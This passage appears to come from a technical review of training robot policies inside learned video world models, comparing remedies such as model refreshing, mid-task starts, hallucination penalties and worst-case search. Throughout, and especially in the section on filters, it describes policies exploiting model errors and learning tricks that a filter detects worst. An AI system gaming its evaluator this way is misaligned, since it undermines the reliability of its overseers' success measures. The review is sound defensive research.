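The first remedy keeps long rollouts stable. The generator produces video in short chunks, and for each chunk it receives the four latest frames and the first frame of the rollout. The first frame is always a real image, so it provides a fixed reference for the layout of the scene. During training, the researchers add slight noise to the recent frames but not to the first one, because in a rollout the recent frames will be imperfect predictions. Without the first frame, the LPIPS error over 512 frames rose from 0.091 to 0.133, and objects drifted or disappeared. Without the noise, the error rose only to 0.099.

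The second remedy starts some rollouts in the middle of a task. If a policy usually fails when the robot's fingers reach the mug, the model can start from recorded frames just before contact instead of predicting the whole approach. Errors then have less time to build up, so the rollout is more likely to stay within the safe horizon. The researchers choose one starting point per task, near where the original policy tends to fail.

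The third remedy is to retrain the world model as the policy changes. The researchers train the world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrain the model on them, and continue.

They tested the system on LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks in a conventional simulator. The simulator stands in for reality here. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, and each method could use 2,500 LIBERO attempts per suite. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains policies inside a world model.

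| Training | Average, one demonstration per task | Longest tasks, one demonstration per task | Average, all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 14.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% | 96.0% |

The researchers also tested reduced versions of the system on two of the suites. The full version raised average success from 50.0% to 82.5%. A version that never refreshed its model and used only the first 1,500 attempts already reached 75.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on refreshing. Adding 1,000 attempts by the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. New data evidently helps more when it comes from the current policy. Before the refresh, simulated success kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged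 behind, but afterwards the gap narrowed.

Without the mid-task starts, the average was 79.7%, or 2.8 points lower. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test attempts per suite. If so, the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 1.8 points, so the benefit of mid-task starts could be partly luck. The 5-point benefit of refreshing is less likely to be luck, although the paper gives only one result per version and results also vary between training runs.

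On a Franka arm, average success over three real tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On a less precise Piper arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. Each figure is based on 90 attempts. A different VLA policy on the Piper arm improved from 34.4% to 56.7%.

The researchers skipped refreshing in these robot experiments to save effort, so the results provide no evidence about it. They trained the world model on attempts by several versions of the policy, saved at different points of its imitation training, to get more varied behaviour. This took 120 attempts per Franka task. At 10 steps per second and up to 160 steps per attempt, that is at most about half an hour of motion per task, not counting scene resets.

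The researchers note that they have no theory of how prediction errors affect the policy and no upper bound on the resulting loss. They tested only tabletop tasks, and expect errors to build up more in longer tasks and on mobile robots.

### Starting at every stage of a long task

*WoVR+* (2026), published in October by much of the same team, extends the system to longer tasks and to robots with several cameras. The model now predicts the views of a head camera and two wrist cameras. To tie each command to a place in the image, the researchers draw the commanded hand position into every view as a circle. The circle's size shows distance, and its colour shows the gripper's opening.

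They also changed how the policy explores. Reinforcement learning adds random variation to the policy's actions to find better ones. This policy plans 16 actions at a time, and independent noise on each makes the arm jitter, which the world model predicts poorly. The new version draws one random vector z and adds it to all the actions in a chunk:

ε₁ = ε₂ = … = ε₁₆ = z

Exploration is safer when it stays within the kinds of movement that the model can predict. When actions share the same noise, each one varies as much as it would with independent noise, but the arm moves smoothly to one side. In a simulated bottle task, the policy's success rate rose from 70.7% to 91.8% with shared noise and to 74.2% with independent noise. In a bell task, it rose from 72.7% to 93.8% with shared noise and to 86.3% with independent noise.

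Long tasks cause a further problem. If the policy completes stage j with probability p_j, the share of rollouts that reach stage m is

q_m = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_{m−1}

If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, only 51% of rollouts reach the fourth stage, and by then the model has been predicting from its own frames for a long time. In a phone-packing task that takes about 70 seconds, these long rollouts increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Rollouts that started from recorded frames at the beginning of a stage gave more accurate estimates.

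They therefore started rollouts at all four stages and rewarded the completion of each stage separately. They tested each version 20 times on the real robot, always from the beginning of the task.

| Training in the world model | Whole task | Last stage, if reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6 of 7 |
| From the beginning, one reward at the end | 50% | 10 of 11 |
| From the beginning, a reward per stage | 55% | 11 of 16 |
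| From one critical moment, as in a simplified WoVR | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| From every stage, as often as rollouts normally reach it | 20% | 4 of 18 |
| From every stage, equally often | 75% | 15 of 16 |

The fifth row shows a risk of shortening rollouts. This version had the same short rollouts and stage rewards as the best one, but the policy got too little practice at closing the box and performed worse than before training. The best version had only four more successes out of 20 than the version in the third row, a difference that could be due to chance.

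Across six shorter real tasks, the average success rate rose from 39.2% to 55.8% after the team recorded 120 attempts per task. Engineers must still define the stages and have recordings of the start of each one.

Another comparison in the paper helps explain the weak results of direct training in LIBERO. With the same limited number of attempts, direct training in a conventional simulator reached 68.8% on the bottle task and 79.3% on the bell task. Without that limit, it reached 94.5% and 98.8%, slightly better than training in the world model, which has the advantage of needing less real interaction.

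### Reducing the reward for doubtful frames

*HaWMPO*, published in September 2026, leaves the world model and the starting points alone and changes the reward. Its scoring network gives every eight predicted frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues then reduce the reward R to

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a simulated success earns 0.85 instead of 1. The penalty is mild because the policy can still learn something useful from a rollout with visual flaws.

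The formula is weaker than it looks because the training algorithm, GRPO, only compares rollouts within a group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts succeeds and the rest earn nothing, the success gets a normalized reward of 2.5 whether its original reward was 1 or 0.7. A hallucinated success therefore keeps its full weight if the group contains no genuine success. Such groups may be common early in training on a hard task.

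On three LIBERO suites, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. The same system without the scoring network, which is WoVR without refreshing, reached 60.9%. Nearly all of the 2.8-point difference comes from one suite, where adding the network raised success from 69.2% to 77.2%. The other two suites averaged 56.9% with the network and 56.8% without it. In one of these, the penalty lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6%, although a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised it to 66.2%. Choosing α well therefore requires tests outside the world model. On a humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 without the scoring network and 27 before reinforcement learning.

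The scoring network distinguished clips with hallucinations from clips without them with an AUC of 0.94, but the test included only 50 clips. Image quality alone had an AUC of 0.31, worse than guessing, yet it makes up a quarter of the target that Chen and colleagues trained the network to predict. They acknowledge that their measures may miss some kinds of hallucination.

### Choosing actions by their worst plausible outcome

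Another way to counter optimistic rollouts is to look for pessimistic ones. StressDream, the search for rare failures by Seo and colleagues, adjusts a rollout's starting noise ε to raise the score

C = log p(yes) − log p(no)

where p(yes) is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a specified failure occurs. A robust choice is the action a whose worst plausible video is least bad:

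a\* = argmin_a max_ε C(video generated from ε and a)

Seo and colleagues used the search to improve a VLA policy on six real tasks. They had 40 successful demonstrations per task, some of which succeeded only by luck, such as one that dropped an open bag of coffee from a height without spilling it. If the search found a failure for a demonstration's actions, they gave that demonstration a weight of 0.1 in further training instead of 1. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. To adapt the world model, they needed about 150 remote-controlled attempts per task, including failures.

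In a toy driving task with known physics, the search produced many false alarms when the noise didn't have to stay statistically typical. The search also couldn't get a driving model that had never trained on collisions to generate one. The score can rise without any meaningful change in the video. One rollout takes several minutes with the models used.

StressDream can't expose every exploit. If the model always makes a mug vanish under a box, changing the starting noise won't bring it back. A worst-case test also doesn't measure how often a failure happens. The careful grasp and the snatch can both fail in the model, so the test alone gives no reason to prefer either.

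### Repairing the model with human judgments

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose correcting the world model without new robot recordings. A person sees two predicted transitions and picks the more realistic one. For transitions A and B, training adjusts the model so that

P(A preferred) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

agrees with the person's choices, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two transitions. If the model gives an untouched mug a probability of 0.8 of rising and 0.2 of staying put, it starts with only a 20% chance of agreeing with a person who picks the mug that stays. Training raises that number.

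Evaluators have to be asked how realistic the agents' behavior is. In the paper's example, one agent reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps to go around it. An evaluator judging task performance might prefer the first agent and so reinforce the exploit.

To reduce the number of labels needed, RENEW trains three copies of the model and requests labels mainly for situations where their predictions differ. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 labels chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of labels on randomly chosen situations. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, randomly chosen labels made the pretrained model worse, while targeted labels improved it. Training a model from scratch with labels took about a million of them to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded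 transitions, so the method is suited only to repairing existing models.

Several gaps remain before this method could be used on a robot simulator. A program that knew the correct transitions supplied the labels, so the method is untested with people. In two tasks with continuous states, random questions beat targeted ones when each question compared two candidates. A diffusion model also doesn't directly supply the probabilities p_A and p_B. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not train a policy in the repaired model to see whether the policy exploited fewer errors.

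### Can uncertainty stop a bad rollout?

Earlier work also used disagreement between copies of a model to restrain a policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues summarise two examples from 2020: MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward, and MOReL ends a rollout when disagreement passes a threshold. Both restrict the policy to familiar situations, which can prevent it from finding better behaviour. Copies trained on the same recordings can also share a shortcut. If all of them have learned to predict a rising mug whenever the gripper is half closed, they will agree even when that prediction is wrong.

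Newer methods, such as the video model described in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), estimate uncertainty for each part of a frame. In one rollout, the robot seemed to pick up a carrot that had appeared from nowhere, and the model marked that region as uncertain. It also marked areas hidden behind the robot, so a filter that rejects every rollout with an uncertain region might remove many ordinary ones in which the arm blocks the view.

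*MEND* (2026) scores the plausibility of each token in a world model's predicted features, without using labelled errors. It can move suspicious tokens towards more plausible values or save them for later training. In single-step predictions, the most suspicious fifth of tokens contained about a third of the total error, compared with the fifth expected by chance. The remaining two thirds or so was in tokens rated less suspicious.

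However, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites work in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made policies worse. The smaller of Amigo and colleagues' two models was also far too confident. The survey distinguishes a wrong uncertainty estimate from a correct warning that the planner ignores, because improving the estimate helps only in the first case.

These studies show that some signals are related to prediction error or mark visible hallucinations, but none shows that a signal inside a world model predicts which errors a policy will exploit. Tang and colleagues' probes, which helped discard unfinished videos, predicted human ratings of plausibility. Tian and colleagues' planning study came closest to testing exploited errors, and neither the predicted cost nor the distance from the training data helped much to identify the plans that failed.

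During training, a policy can also learn to exploit a filter's errors. Suppose the snatch falsely appears to succeed in 85% of rollouts, and a filter rejects 80% of these false successes. The snatch's apparent success rate falls to 17%, so the policy returns to the careful grasp, which scores 60%. But if another trick has the same apparent success rate before filtering and the filter rejects only 20% of its false successes, that trick still scores 68%, and the policy will learn it instead. A filter's average accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the trick it detects worst.

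Kim and colleagues, who measured the regret of planners in block pushing, use the training data to decide when to trust a plan. For each alternative action b, they calculate a margin:

margin = (predicted value of the plan − predicted value of b) − ε ‖w_b − w_plan‖

ε is the model's error on test recordings. Each weight w is how often the planner would take an action divided by how often that action appears in the recordings. The double bars stand for the root mean square over the recordings. If the margin is negative, the predicted advantage is too small to outweigh the possible error.

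In the mug example, snatches make up 2% of the recordings. For a planner that always snatches, the weight is 1/0.02 = 50 on snatches and 0 on careful grasps. For the careful alternative, it is 0 on snatches and 1/0.98 = 1.02 on careful grasps. The difference is

√(0.98 × 1.02² + 0.02 × 50²) ≈ 7.1

The model predicts an advantage of 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 for the snatch. Even with an error ε of 0.05, the margin is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, so the snatch fails the test. If half the recordings were snatches, the difference would be 2 and the margin would be positive with the same error.

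In simulated block pushing, decisions that passed a similar test for single scenes had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. In a robot-arm task with contact, the figures were 0.07 and 0.38. This is good evidence that checking coverage can identify risky decisions, at least when a planner picks a single action from a set.

### Comparing costs and gains

| Remedy | New real data | Measured gain |
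|---|---|---|
| Refreshing the model | 1,000 attempts per ten LIBERO tasks | 5.0 points more than the same amount of old-policy data |
| Starting near a critical moment | None, if recordings of that moment exist | 2.8 points in LIBERO |
| Starting equally often at every stage | None, if recordings of each stage exist | 55% to 75% on one real task |
| Reducing the reward for hallucinations | None | 2.8 points in LIBERO, nearly all from one suite |
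| Weighting demonstrations by their worst outcome | About 150 attempts per task to adapt the model | 39% to 71% over six real tasks |
| Human judgments with targeted questions | None, but 1,600 labels | 93.2% to 97.2% correct transitions in a toy maze, compared with random questions |

The gains were measured on different tasks and from different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. It is more useful to compare the information each remedy adds. New recordings and human judgments can correct the model's wrong predictions about an action's effect, while the other remedies only change how much the policy relies on what the model already predicts.

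### A decision procedure

If simulated success keeps rising while real success has stalled, an engineer could take the following steps, starting with the checks that need the least robot time. The order is based on the evidence, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Find the fault. The engineer replays the actions of several high-scoring rollouts on the real robot. If the predicted frames are right and the reward model is wrong, the reward model needs the repair. If the frames are wrong, the engineer continues with step 2.

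2. Shorten the rollouts if the error builds up over time. To check this, the engineer restarts the world model from real frames recorded during the replay, about a second before contact, and gives it the same remaining actions. If it now predicts the real outcome, the engineer should start training rollouts at such moments and spread them over all stages of the task. Each rollout must still be long enough to show the outcome. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and 36% when it looked thirty ahead. Replanning from real observations after every step raised the five-step version only to 30%.

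3. Patch the model if the error remains after the restart. The model then mispredicts the action even from a correct starting point. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) points out that such an error can begin in the encoder, the part that predicts the next state, or the decoder, so the engineer should first check that the encoder has kept the object. New recordings should include the exploiting actions and near misses. For a rough number, Kim and colleagues count an action as rare if its share of the n recordings is below 1/(kM), where k is the number of possible actions and M is a chosen limit on the weights. With 1,000 recordings, two kinds of grasp and M = 10, that share is 5%. Snatches make up 2%, so about 30 clips are missing. After retraining, the engineer should train the policy again and look for new exploits as well as the old one.

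4. Discard doubtful rollouts while the patch is in preparation, but only if the filter works on replayed rollouts from the current policy. It must reject enough false successes for the trick to score below the best legitimate behaviour, after counting the genuine successes that it also rejects. If it can't do that, training should pause. A planner can instead refuse any plan with a negative margin and use a well-tested action. If more search lowers the predicted cost without improving real results, the engineer should reduce the search.

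5. Return to the real robot if two rounds of patching bring no real improvement, or if each patch only leads to a new trick. Two rounds is a rule of thumb. The engineer should return sooner if success depends on something the recordings don't reveal, such as a mug's weight, or if a mistake could injure someone, in which case the real trials also need physical safeguards. The world model can still help to find situations worth testing. The final choice between policies should rest on real attempts that played no part in training or tuning. With 100 attempts per policy, the standard error at a success rate near 50% is about 5 points.
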